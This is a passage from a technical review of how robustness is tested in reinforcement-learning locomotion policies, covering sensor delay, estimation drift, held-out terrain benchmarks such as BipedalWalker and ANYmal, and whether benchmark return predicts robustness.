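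The evidence better supports calling torso height "not essential" than "uninformative". Torso height can be useful but replaceable, because a policy can infer it from the tilt and joint angles while a foot is on the ground. Ordinary training gives the policy no reason to prefer either source, since both are perfect in the simulator. Adding noise to one gives the policy a reason to use the other, but the designer must know which sensor is likely to fail.

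The team also trained SAC and the oscillators without varying the simulator, then tested them on a real four-legged, cat-sized robot with springs between its motors and limbs. SAC averaged 0.81 m/s in simulation but 0.04 m/s on the robot, while the oscillators averaged 0.55 and 0.36 m/s. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands and the simulation left out the motors' dynamics, so sensor errors were not the obvious cause of the reversed ranking.

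### Which sensors a gait depends on

*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly a policy's actions depend on each input. The simulated four-legged robot received nine kinds of feedback, 64 numbers in all. The study used *integrated gradients*, a method that gradually moves an input from a reference value to its actual value and adds up the effect on the output.

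Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the total importance of the inputs in trotting, bounding and getting up after a fall. These four kinds of input remained key for trotting and bounding when the researchers trained those gaits on rough ground. Within each stride, the most important input alternated between joint positions and linear velocity.

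A high score alone doesn't prove that a policy needs an input. Torso height would presumably score high for Raffin and colleagues' SAC policy, though a policy can do without it. To address this, Yu and colleagues trained new policies with different sets of inputs. Policies that received only the four key kinds of input performed about as well as those that received all nine, while leaving out key kinds significantly reduced performance or the share of training runs that succeeded. Body position was not among the key kinds, which fits the finding that torso height is dispensable.

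Linear velocity is a particular weakness because legged robots usually have no sensor for it and estimate it from other readings. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) found the velocity estimate more useful than the other two it tested, foot height and foot contact.

### Faults during training: the Real-World RL suite

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mostly tested whether an algorithm can learn at all when the faults are present from the start, so their results are not stress tests of a finished policy. They used two algorithms: D4PG, a version of DDPG that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards, and DMPO, which improves its policy by giving more weight to actions with high estimated value. Each trained for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds.

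The team tested observation and action delays of up to 20 steps, and both quickly reduced the return. Delayed rewards did much less harm. On most tasks, the return fell significantly only when the reward arrived 100 steps late, though the humanoid was more sensitive. When failures were mild, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones. One likely reason is that a stuck reading starts out correct and gradually becomes wrong, while a dropped one jumps to zero.

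They then combined the faults at three levels:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Action delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Noise on observations and actions (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance and length of a dropout | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Chance and length of a stuck reading | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |

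Each level also included late rewards, irrelevant extra inputs and some variation in the robot's body, and the two harder levels repeated each action for several steps. These were the mean returns at the end of training, out of about 1,000:

| Task and algorithm | No faults | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Walker, DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
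| Quadruped, D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Quadruped, DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
| Humanoid, D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |
| Humanoid, DMPO | 788 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the easy settings, each fault alone left performance close to the best possible, so testing faults one at a time would have missed most of the drop from combining them. The four-legged robot did best, probably because it is naturally more stable.

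The levels are harsher than their names suggest. The easy level's delays would total 120 ms at 50 Hz, a common control rate for legged robots. On the hard level, each sensor reads zero about half the time if a new dropout can start only after the last one ends. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also described their learners as naive and not designed for such conditions. Policies that have a memory or take past actions as input might do considerably better.

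### Latency in legged robots, 2025 and 2026

Recent work includes direct tests of finished policies. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained a simulated Unitree Go2 on rough ground, with and without a penalty for energy use, using 12 random seeds for each version. They then added a control delay of 20 ms, which is one step of the policy. The table gives the error in the robot's velocity:

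| Policy | No added delay | 20 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Without energy penalty | 0.17 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| With energy penalty | 0.19 m/s | 0.26 m/s |

A single step of delay reversed the ranking of the two policies. The policy without the penalty had learned a bounding gait, with all four feet off the ground 22% to 26% of the time, while the other policy trotted and always kept at least one foot down. A robot in the air cannot push against the ground to correct a mistimed movement, so the researchers' explanation is plausible.

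The trials on a real Go2 followed the same pattern. Both policies completed all five runs on flat ground. On a course with two raised platforms and a downward ramp, the trotting policy completed four of five runs and the bounding policy completed none. The bounding policy also exceeded the robot's operating limits far more often on that course, so delay may not have been the only reason for its failures.

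Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, studied a much longer delay. The Mini Pupper 2, a $300 four-legged robot, takes 76 ms to respond to a command, which is a phase lag of 77 degrees at its stride rate of 2.8 Hz. An LSTM learned to walk with this delay directly in simulation, but a network without memory needed gradually harder training stages.

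The researchers then delayed the joint readings by another 320 ms. The LSTM kept producing a steady rhythm, while the other network's movements shrank to about a third of the size of the LSTM's. The test shows that the LSTM generates its own rhythm, much like Raffin and colleagues' oscillators. It does not show that a robot would stay upright with such a delay, because both networks received observations from their training environments and their actions did not affect later observations.

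On the real robot, only 6 of the LSTM's 60 inputs came from sensors, which measured rotation and the direction of gravity. A learned model of the motors supplied the joint positions. The robot walked in every commanded direction but veered slightly when walking forward.

Weddington and colleagues also found that noise in the joint readings distorted the gait more than setting them all to zero, once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.2. They measured noise of 0.101 radians in the robot's joint positions and 3.17 radians per second in its joint velocities, and concluded that only the positions were worth using. The evidence is weaker for velocities, because the test added noise of the same numerical size to positions, velocities and torques at once.

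Several teams found they had to include delay in training. For the Bolt biped, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* lists actuator delay and joint friction as indispensable for transfer to the real robot. The humanoid in *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) jittered unless training included delay. Random delays made training difficult, so the team gave half of the simulated robots a constant delay of one step.

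A policy can also come to depend on the delay it trained with. *Reflex* (2026) trained a humanoid to catch objects while varying the latency. In a test with accurate simulator data in place of camera images, the humanoid caught 91.9% of the objects with a 60-millisecond delay but only 82.7% with no delay. These figures come from a single training run for catching rather than walking, but a stress test should probably include delays both shorter and longer than those in training.

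### Real estimation errors drift

Most of the noise in these tests is independent from one time step to the next. This is a reasonable model of electrical noise in a joint sensor, but a poor model of errors in quantities the robot has to estimate. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) found that its robot measured orientation and angular velocity very accurately and linear velocity reasonably accurately, but that its position estimate drifted.

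Drift arises because the robot adds up small errors. At 50 Hz, independent velocity errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s produce a typical position error of about 4 cm after 10 seconds. A constant velocity error of 0.1 m/s produces a position error of 1 m in the same time. A constant error also changes how the robot moves. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a four-legged robot that was supposed to step in place drifted across the floor because its velocity estimate was off. Adding a positive offset to the estimated sideways velocity made the robot move the other way until the estimate read zero.

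Errors can also depend on the gait. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), the velocity estimate became much less accurate when a two-legged robot ran faster than 3 m/s. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) reports that walking makes velocity errors oscillate. The team trained a network on real-robot data to predict corrections to the estimate, then used its predictions to add realistic noise in simulation.

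A simple way to simulate drift is to let each error carry over part of the previous one:

$$b_{t+1} = \rho\, b_t + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\xi_t, \qquad \rho = e^{-\Delta t / T}$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a fresh Gaussian number, $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\sigma$ is the typical error and $T$ is roughly how long an error lasts. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives independent noise, and a very large $T$ gives a nearly constant bias. For errors that last about two seconds at 50 Hz, $\rho$ is 0.99. Testing several values of $T$ with the same $\sigma$ would show whether a policy is more sensitive to the size of an error or to its persistence. An even harsher test uses an adversary that chooses the orientation error at every step.

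In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform a 43-second dance, first with ordinary noise and then with errors that imitate the drift of a real position estimate. The second policy's final training reward was lower (35.4, compared with 40.3 for the first), partly because it received less accurate information. On the real robot, the first policy completed the dance only on a foam mat with someone steadying it by hand. The second danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without support and reacted less to false position readings.

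This is weak evidence, since the floor, operator and session were not matched. Shehata later switched the simulated drift off again and made the leg movements smaller, and the resulting versions danced the full 43 seconds. These versions started from the drift-trained network, so it is unclear how much the drift training still helped.

Adding noise to the simulator's true state, even realistic noise, misses some errors that come from the state estimator. A common type of estimator assumes that a foot on the ground is not moving and calculates the body's velocity from the leg joints. When the foot slips, that assumption is wrong, and the velocity estimate gets worse just as the robot needs to recover. To reproduce this error, the tester has to run the estimator in the simulator on a slippery floor.

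## Terrain the policy was not trained on

Outdoor ground varies in shape as well as slipperiness, and a robot may come to a staircase or a ditch unlike anything in its training. *Held-out terrain* is ground of a shape or difficulty that researchers keep out of training for use in tests.

### How a program builds terrain

Most simulators represent uneven ground as a *height field*, a grid with one height at each point. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, generated hills this way to train the four-legged ANYmal at ETH Zurich. The height at grid point $(i,j)$ was

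$$h_{ij} = P_{ij}(f, A) + u_{ij}$$

Here $P$ is Perlin noise, a standard recipe for smooth random bumps, with frequency $f$ and amplitude $A$. The second term is a separate random number for each point, and its range sets the roughness. Two other generators made fields of square blocks and staircases:

| Terrain | Parameters and training ranges |
|---|---|
| Hills | Roughness 0–5 cm, frequency 0.2–1.0, amplitude 0.2–3.0 m |
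| Steps | Block width 10–50 cm, maximum block height 5–30 cm |
| Stairs | Step width 10–50 cm, step height 2–20 cm |

The program generates the ground from these parameters and a random seed, so one setting can produce any number of different hills.

A height field cannot contain a vertical wall, because neighboring grid points are some distance apart. With 2 cm between points, the front of a 20 cm stair becomes a ramp of about 84 degrees. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that their policy learned to use these ramps in simulation and then did poorly on real stairs, so they rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes.

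### What "held out" can mean

The mildest test keeps the generator's settings and changes only the seed, which changes stairs very little. If a policy trains on 1,000 staircases drawn evenly from the ranges in the table, a new staircase from the same ranges will typically differ from the most similar training one by about 4 mm. Packer and colleagues called success on such a staircase "interpolation".

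A tester can go beyond the training range, for example by using 25 cm stairs for a policy trained only on lower ones. A tester can also use a new class of ground, such as stairs for a policy trained only on hills, or mud for one trained only on solid ground. A new class is not always harder, since two shallow steps may be easier to cross than a steep hill.

A test *leaks* when the test terrain influences training. This usually happens when the same generator produces both the training and test terrain, and researchers call a course unseen even though its settings lie inside the ranges they trained on. A test can also leak when researchers use scores on the test course to choose the learning rate or other training settings.

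The published range of terrain can also overstate what a policy was trained on. Lee and colleagues' training program favored terrain on which the robot made progress 50% to 90% of the time, and it adjusted the terrain as the policy improved. A policy trained this way may have had little practice at the hardest settings in the range. A record of the terrain used in training would be more informative than the limits of the terrain generator.

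### Hurdles as practice for other changes

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) tested whether training on difficult ground prepares a policy for other kinds of change. They trained a planar two-legged walker and a four-legged robot in MuJoCo, either on a flat course or on one with hurdles of varying height and width. The policies could sense the ground ahead; the walker's, for example, received 50 height readings from 2 m behind the robot to 8 m in front.

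The researchers then changed the ground friction, added rubble, altered the motor strength or tilted the ground. The policies' observations did not include these changes. Policies trained on hurdles tended to do better than those trained on flat ground, sometimes notably so.

This suggests that terrain training helps with slippery floors and weak motors. But the comparison used "representative" policies, so it doesn't show how much the result varied between training runs. Heess and colleagues also scaled the returns separately for each test setting and published them only as a chart. Readers can therefore compare the two policies within a setting, but can't tell how much of its nominal return each one lost.

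They did not test why hurdles helped. One plausible reason is that repeated jumping and landing puts the robot in many unusual postures, which may help in the same way as the varied starting postures in Rajeswaran and colleagues' push test.

### BipedalWalker and its test courses

Much of the later work on held-out terrain uses BipedalWalker, a two-dimensional robot with two legs and four motors. It earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. The Hardcore course mixes stumps, pits and stairs, and researchers usually consider it solved when a policy reaches an average return of 300 over 100 episodes.

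Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* to study a *curriculum*, a training sequence that becomes harder as the policy improves. POET keeps a collection of terrains, each with its own policy, and repeatedly alters the terrains, trains the policies and tries policies from one terrain on another. It produced policies for terrains that could not be solved by training on them directly or by gradually increasing the difficulty towards the same terrain. However, each policy specializes in a single terrain with a fixed seed, so its success there does not show that it can handle terrain it was not trained on.

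*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which trains one policy for many terrains. ACCEL favors terrains with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own. The best possible return is unknown, so ACCEL estimates regret from how far the policy's results exceed its critic's predictions. After training on a terrain, it makes a few small random changes to the terrain's settings and keeps the new version if the estimated regret is high.

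The table gives mean returns on Hardcore and on four courses that each isolate one obstacle. Sizes are in the simulator's units. PLR (Prioritized Level Replay) also returns to high-regret terrains but does not alter them. Each figure covers ten training runs, with 100 episodes per run:

| Course | Domain randomization | PLR | ACCEL, full-range start | ACCEL, easy start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcore | 24 | 83 | 163 | 236 |
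| Stairs (five steps, height 2) | 23 | 48 | 59 | 92 |
| Pit (width 5) | 11 | 46 | 50 | 133 |
| Stump (height 2) | −5 | 8 | 45 | 189 |
| Roughness 5 | 52 | 127 | 212 | 249 |

The four isolated obstacles were not new to these policies. The training generator allowed stairs of up to nine steps and height 5, pits up to 10 wide, stumps up to 5 high and roughness up to 10. Parker-Holder and colleagues also used Hardcore scores to choose the basic training settings. Using test scores this way probably affects the absolute scores more than the ranking, because all the methods shared those settings.

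Policies trained with domain randomization practiced on terrain drawn from the same full range and still did badly, so including an obstacle in the training range does not guarantee that a policy learns to cross it. Many of the random terrains were too hard to be useful. The researchers suggest that policies facing them learned to avoid the penalty for falling instead of moving forward.

A second experiment left stairs out of training by using POET's smaller set of five parameters. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 73% of the roughness episodes, 61% of the pits and 44% of the stumps, but only 12% of the stairs. Agents trained with PLR solved 2% of the stairs, and those trained with ALP-GMM, another curriculum method, solved 1%. The lack of practice may not fully explain ACCEL's low score on stairs, because they were also its worst course when training included them.

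The researchers then tested ACCEL on the settings of six very difficult terrains that POET had solved. They drew 100 new terrains per setting for each of ten trained policies, and the average success rates ranged from 0% to 12%. These rates are not directly comparable with POET's successes, because POET had needed to solve only one familiar terrain per setting.

Much of ACCEL's advantage over PLR came from starting on easy ground. Across these five courses and an almost flat one, PLR averaged 103, ACCEL with the full-range start averaged 141, and ACCEL with the easy start averaged 203. The easy start accounts for about 62 points of the 100-point lead. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) examines the same question for four-legged robots and includes an easy version of domain randomization in its comparison.

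Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, arrange terrains in a graph from easier to harder. Their method moves along a path only after the policy reaches a set return, and they report better generalization than with domain randomization, PLR or ACCEL. *TRACED* (2025) still tests on the same six BipedalWalker courses, and *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) still uses the eight-parameter generator. Reusing public courses for years also leaks test information, though more slowly, because researchers tend to keep and publish the methods that do well on them.

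### Blind robots on soft and loose ground

A *blind* policy has no camera or laser scanner and gets information about the ground only through the robot's own movements. Lee and colleagues trained a teacher policy that received the true shape of the simulated terrain. They then trained a blind policy to imitate the teacher, using the last two seconds of readings from the joints and a motion sensor in the body.

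The blind policy was trained only on solid ground, but in 2020 real ANYmal robots used it to walk through mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation. They averaged 0.45 m/s on moss, 0.34 m/s in mud and 0.25 m/s through vegetation. A conventional controller averaged about 0.20 m/s on moss and in mud, excluding its falls.

The same policy controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. With only four hours of data, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 falls per hour at 95% confidence.

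The policy was not trained on mud or vegetation, but its training did include some of their effects on the robot, through slippery hills with an average friction coefficient of about 0.3 and external forces on the body. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the surroundings from the policy's internal signals. In vegetation, this network reconstructed a force against the direction of travel, and on a wet whiteboard, its friction estimate fell as soon as a foot slipped. The policy may therefore have handled new ground by responding to it as a mixture of drag, slipping and bumps.

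A blind robot usually has to hit an obstacle before it can respond. ANYmal's left front foot normally rose 12.9 cm, too low for a 16.8 cm step. After the foot struck the step, the policy lifted it as high as 22.5 cm and the robot climbed up. Reacting to contact does not work at a cliff, where the first contact comes too late. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

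### Robots that map the ground ahead

Miki and colleagues gave ANYmal a map of ground heights, built from camera or laser scanner data. They compared their map-guided policy with Lee and colleagues' blind policy on wooden steps, with ten trials per height. The blind robot's success rate dropped at 20 cm, while the map-guided one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. The trials used a real robot, but the step heights were within the training range, which went up to 40 cm.

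A terrain map lets a robot move faster but introduces new ways to fail. A reflective floor can appear in the map as a trench, and an overhanging branch as a tall obstacle. Snow can leave the map empty or hide the solid ground below. Foot slip also causes errors in the robot's position estimate, which distort the map.

The researchers prepared the policy for such errors by corrupting the map in training. They used ordinary noise in 60% of cases, large offsets in 30% and noise that hid the terrain almost completely in 10%. They then tried several deceptive obstacles on the real robot:

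- A foam block looked solid but gave way. The policy lowered its estimate of the ground height after contact.
- The sensors could not see a clear acrylic block properly. The robot walked as if the floor were flat, hit the block and then adjusted.
- With the sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair but still climbed two steps. It landed hard on the way down and kept its balance.

The policy also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes without a fall. But the robot could step off a narrow cliff or miss a stepping stone. Its sensors cannot detect ground hidden behind an edge, and the policy filled the gap in the map with a continuous surface.

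A policy that uses a terrain map can fall because of the terrain or because of errors in the map, so a tester needs to vary the two separately. Testing the policy on the same step with an accurate map, an empty map and a wrong map would show whether it is the terrain or the map error that it cannot handle. For a blind policy, which has no map, it is more useful to vary the height of the obstacle and the part of the leg that hits it.

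Newer map- and camera-guided robots cross more of the terrain that was difficult in 2022. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a single policy takes a four-legged robot over stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches, using only onboard sensors and computing. The robot briefly reaches 6 m/s while dropping from obstacles.

### Ground that moves up and down

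Nearly all these tests use ground that stays still until the robot disturbs it. In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025) studied a Unitree Go2 on a 13-meter steel and concrete bridge that bounces about twice per second. They trained five gaits in simulation under three conditions: a rigid bridge, a moving bridge with a reward for keeping a constant height above its surface, and a moving bridge with a reward for keeping a constant height above the ground below. Each of the 15 policies came from a single training run.

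The policies trained on the rigid bridge got much lower returns when the bridge moved. With the standard gait, the robot fell behind the commanded speed and drifted sideways fast enough to leave the bridge in under 10 seconds. The policies trained on a moving bridge walked mostly straight on it, but they drifted when the bridge was still, whereas the rigid-trained policy did not.

The stated size of the simulated motion is puzzling because a smooth oscillation of ±0.1 m at 2 Hz has a peak acceleration of 15.8 m/s², above the limit of 9.81 m/s² that the researchers set for training. If 0.1 m is the full distance from top to bottom, the peak is 7.9 m/s², which is within the limit.

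On the real bridge, an operator steered the robot and corrected its sideways drift, so the trials could not confirm the most serious failure from the simulation. Stasica and colleagues also left out the pacing gait, in which both legs on one side move together, because the robot might have fallen off. The policies trained on a moving bridge were steadier. Those trained on the rigid bridge produced the highest foot forces, which fits the simulated results. However, this is only weak evidence of how often the robot would fall under those policies without an operator.

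### What terrain tests say about pushes and payloads

A policy's success on one kind of terrain may be a poor predictor of how it handles other terrain or pushes. In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared blind policies with different lengths of memory. The length made little difference on slopes but a large difference on steps. When they pushed the robot sideways with 50 N for five seconds, the policy with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less from its course than the policy with a single time step of memory.

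Training with pushes does not guarantee success on new terrain either. Stasica and colleagues trained policies with pushes, varied friction and soft ground, but those trained without bridge motion still had trouble on the moving bridge.

Payload tolerance also needs a separate test, because in Yang and colleagues' payload sweep, policies that faced the same five terrains differed widely in success once the torso was much heavier.

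A load can also cause problems on uneven ground that do not appear on flat ground. Lee and colleagues attached 10 kg to ANYmal, 22.7% of the robot's weight. It still walked at about 0.4 m/s in every direction on a flat floor, but it could only climb steps up to 13.4 cm high. Without the load, it had climbed a 16.8 cm step.

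## Comparisons of algorithms: whether benchmark return predicts robustness

In several of the experiments above, the ranking of the algorithms reversed when the test conditions changed. Simple oscillators overtook SAC when both ran on a real robot, and on Hopper, EPOpt succeeded less often than plain PPO in the nominal environment but more often outside the training range. These cases show that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee greater robustness, but they don't show how common such reversals are, which matters to anyone who picks an algorithm from the top of a benchmark table.

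### Five tasks and four kinds of perturbation

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues compared PPO, TRPO and DDPG on Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah and two tasks in which a cart balances a single or double pole. They trained each policy for four million steps, with 12 random seeds per setup and 20 test episodes per condition. They tested four kinds of perturbation: observation noise, action noise, environment noise (new values at every step for properties such as mass, friction, gravity and wind) and domain shift in the same properties. The score for each kind was the area under the curve.

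The researchers also tested whether training with a perturbation helps. The table gives mean returns for PPO on Walker2d. They trained the "plain" policies in the standard simulator and the others with the same kind of perturbation as in the test, at size 0.2.

| Perturbation | Training | Size 0 | Size 0.2 | Size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | Plain | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 |
| Observation noise | Perturbed | 3,683 | 3,036 | 1,304 |
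| Action noise | Plain | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |
| Action noise | Perturbed | 3,597 | 3,044 | 1,952 |
| Environment noise | Plain | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 |
| Environment noise | Perturbed | 3,762 | 3,225 | 2,660 |
| Domain shift | Plain | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 |
| Domain shift | Perturbed | 3,418 | 2,985 | 2,468 |

The plain policies lost about three quarters of their return at the highest level of observation or action noise. Training with noise helped in both cases, even when the test noise was twice as strong as the training noise. It made no clear difference for environment noise or domain shift.

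Training with observation or action noise barely reduced the policies' nominal return, but it greatly reduced their *training return*, the return in the conditions they trained in. With observation noise, training return fell from 3,129 to 1,424, while nominal return fell only from 3,724 to 3,683. Even the plain policies had a lower return in training than in the undisturbed test, probably because of PPO's exploration noise.

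Training with noise sometimes hurt performance. On the double-pole task, policies trained with observation noise scored 161 under that noise, compared with 923 for plain PPO, so they had probably failed to learn the task at all.

### Return and robustness during training

Zhao and colleagues also tracked training return and the area under the curve while training a PPO policy on Walker2d. The two scores rose together at first, then diverged as the policy overfitted to its simulator.

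One plausible reason is that a policy early in training improves most by learning to stay upright, which helps in almost any conditions. Later gains come more from speed and from fitting the details of the simulator. A developer could save the policy at intervals and run a stress test on each copy, since the last one may not be the most robust. But this curve covers only one algorithm on one task, so it doesn't establish when training should stop.

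### Eighteen negative correlations

The best-known result of Zhao and colleagues' study is a table of correlations between training return and robustness score across seven versions of PPO. The versions differed in features such as network size and structure. A negative coefficient means that versions with a higher training return tended to be less robust.

| Perturbation | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Single pole | Double pole |
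|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | −0.760 | −0.203 | −0.946 | −0.132 | −0.033 |
| Action noise | −0.722 | −0.346 | −0.843 | −0.584 | −0.732 |
| Environment noise | −0.457 | −0.473 | −0.046 | −0.665 | 0.025 |
| Domain shift | −0.424 | −0.415 | −0.477 | −0.630 | 0.324 |

Eighteen of the 20 coefficients are negative, and the strongest is −0.946, for HalfCheetah with observation noise. Zhao and colleagues warn against choosing algorithms by training return because of this pattern.

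The individual coefficients are weak evidence, because each rests on only seven points. Each point is a single policy, the one with the best training return among its seeds, although the researchers got similar results with averages over seeds. The usual test of a correlation $r$ between $n$ pairs of values computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With $n = 7$, a correlation coefficient is significant at the 5% level if it is beyond about ±0.75 ($t$ beyond ±2.57). Only three of the 20 coefficients meet this threshold: those for observation noise on Walker2d and for observation noise and action noise on HalfCheetah. Chance alone would produce one on average. Correcting for 20 tests raises the threshold to about ±0.93, and only the coefficient of −0.946 remains significant.

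The agreement in sign is stronger evidence. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 18 or more would be negative about once in 5,000 attempts. But the four coefficients for a task all use the same seven training returns, so they are far from independent. Averaging them within each task gives five values, all negative, from −0.59 for Walker2d to −0.10 for the double pole. That would happen by chance about once in 32 attempts if the five were independent, but they aren't fully independent either, because every task uses the same seven versions of PPO.

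More seriously, training return may differ from the benchmark score. The paper's results cover eight versions of PPO, three of which trained with observation noise, varied simulators or adversarial noise. If the seven versions in the correlations came from these eight, at least two of them trained in harder conditions. On Walker2d, training with observation noise more than halved the training return and improved robustness, but hardly changed the nominal return. Including such a policy lowers the correlation between training return and robustness, even if nominal return and robustness are unrelated.

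The correlations also cover only variants of PPO, and these variants generally learned the tasks. A wider sample that included badly trained policies could well show a positive correlation, since a robot that cannot walk scores poorly with or without perturbations. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Zhao and colleagues drew. Among reasonably well-trained versions of PPO, a higher training return is a poor reason to expect more robustness, and for HalfCheetah with noisy sensors it probably indicates less.

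### No algorithm wins every test

No algorithm family was consistently best in the study. TRPO had the highest mean score in eight of the 12 walking and running conditions, and PPO and DDPG each led in two. PPO led in seven of the eight pole-balancing conditions. Many of these leads were small compared with the differences between seeds.

Some changes to PPO helped more consistently. Reducing each hidden layer of the network from 64 units to 16 raised the mean score in all 20 conditions, though often only slightly. An entropy bonus raised it in 18. The bonus increased the score from 846 to 2,844 for Walker2d with action noise, which fits the theoretical case for entropy, but lowered it from 7,495 to 5,623 for the double pole with environment noise.

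Comparing a learned policy with a conventional controller doesn't give a clear ranking either. Model predictive control uses a physical model to plan a short stretch of movement, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared this approach with a learned policy on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, walking straight at constant speed. The learned policy handled disturbances better and used less energy, but the predictive controller recovered better from larger disturbances. Each controller also tolerated a larger maximum force than the other in one of the two horizontal directions.

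Akki and Chen reported that the learned policy struggled on new terrain, but they tested only that policy on slippery and uneven ground, so the result doesn't show that the predictive controller would have done better. Comparing one controller of each kind is also weak evidence about the two approaches in general, since a different policy or physical model might reverse the result.

The ranking of algorithms can also change as a single disturbance grows. On a cart-pole task in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), SAC scored slightly higher than PPO when the observations contained a small, lasting error. As the error grew, SAC failed quickly and PPO did best. Even large errors barely affected either algorithm when they were very brief.

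In Chen and colleagues' RobustRLlib benchmark, the perturbation a robust method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. SAC trained with domain randomization led the online methods on changed dynamics and command delays. A version of PPO trained against an adversary that alters its observations led on both observation and action errors.

A good average over several perturbations can also hide a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues ranked policies for a simulated G1 humanoid by their return in five conditions beyond the training range. The two highest-scoring policies survived only about a quarter of 20-second episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

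### Rewarding predictable movement

Two studies from 2025 tried to improve both return and robustness by rewarding policies for simple, predictable movement. A method that improves both would show that higher return does not always come at the expense of robustness.

You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, measured predictability by *total correlation*:

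$$C(x_1;\dots;x_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(x_1)\cdots p(x_n)}\right]$$

Total correlation is the amount of information saved by describing a whole sequence at once instead of each part separately. A regular gait has a high total correlation because much of each stride can be predicted from the one before.

Total correlation is hard to compute directly, so their method, MTC, trains a network $q$ to predict the robot's next state and action from recent history. MTC is an extension of SAC with a modified reward:

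$$r^*_t = r_t + \alpha\left[\log\frac{q(z_{t+1}\mid \text{past})}{f(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})} + \log\frac{q(a_t\mid \text{past})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

Here $z$ is a compressed version of the state, produced by another network $f$. The policy loses reward when its states and actions are harder to predict than the randomness added by $f$ and the policy would explain. It can still react to a disturbance when doing so earns enough ordinary reward.

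*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) uses a simpler bonus. Its method, TERL, also extends SAC, and rewards an action when a network can predict it from the previous action and the states just before and after it.

Both studies trained for one million steps with 20 random seeds per task. The table shows the nominal returns on the four tasks they had in common, which come from the DeepMind Control Suite and have a maximum return of 1,000:

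| Task | SAC | MTC | TERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 683 | 933 | 920 |
| Walker Walk | 962 | 967 | 972 |
| Cheetah Run | 811 | 874 | 842 |
| Quadruped Walk | 738 | 944 | 918 |

Both methods beat SAC on all four tasks, so rewarding predictability did not reduce nominal return. But the two studies aren't independent confirmations. They share two authors, and their SAC results for these tasks are identical, including the confidence intervals, which suggests that both used the same SAC runs.

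The robustness results are harder to interpret because the new methods performed better even without perturbations. The main charts in both papers divide each return by that of the best method on the same task. On that scale, SAC averaged about 10% behind MTC across that study's eight tasks before any perturbation. MTC stayed ahead under observation noise, action noise and small changes in mass, but part of its lead came from better nominal performance.

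The TERL study also reports how much of its own return each method kept, which largely removes this advantage. The table includes RPC (Robust Predictable Control), an earlier method that limits how much information a policy uses from the robot's states:

| Perturbation | TERL | RPC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal mass | 75.5% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| 1.5 times the normal mass | 80.3% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
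| Action noise, size 0.30 | 90.1% | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Observation noise, size 0.04 | 92.9% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Observation noise, size 0.10 | 78.8% | 79.9% | 77.7% |

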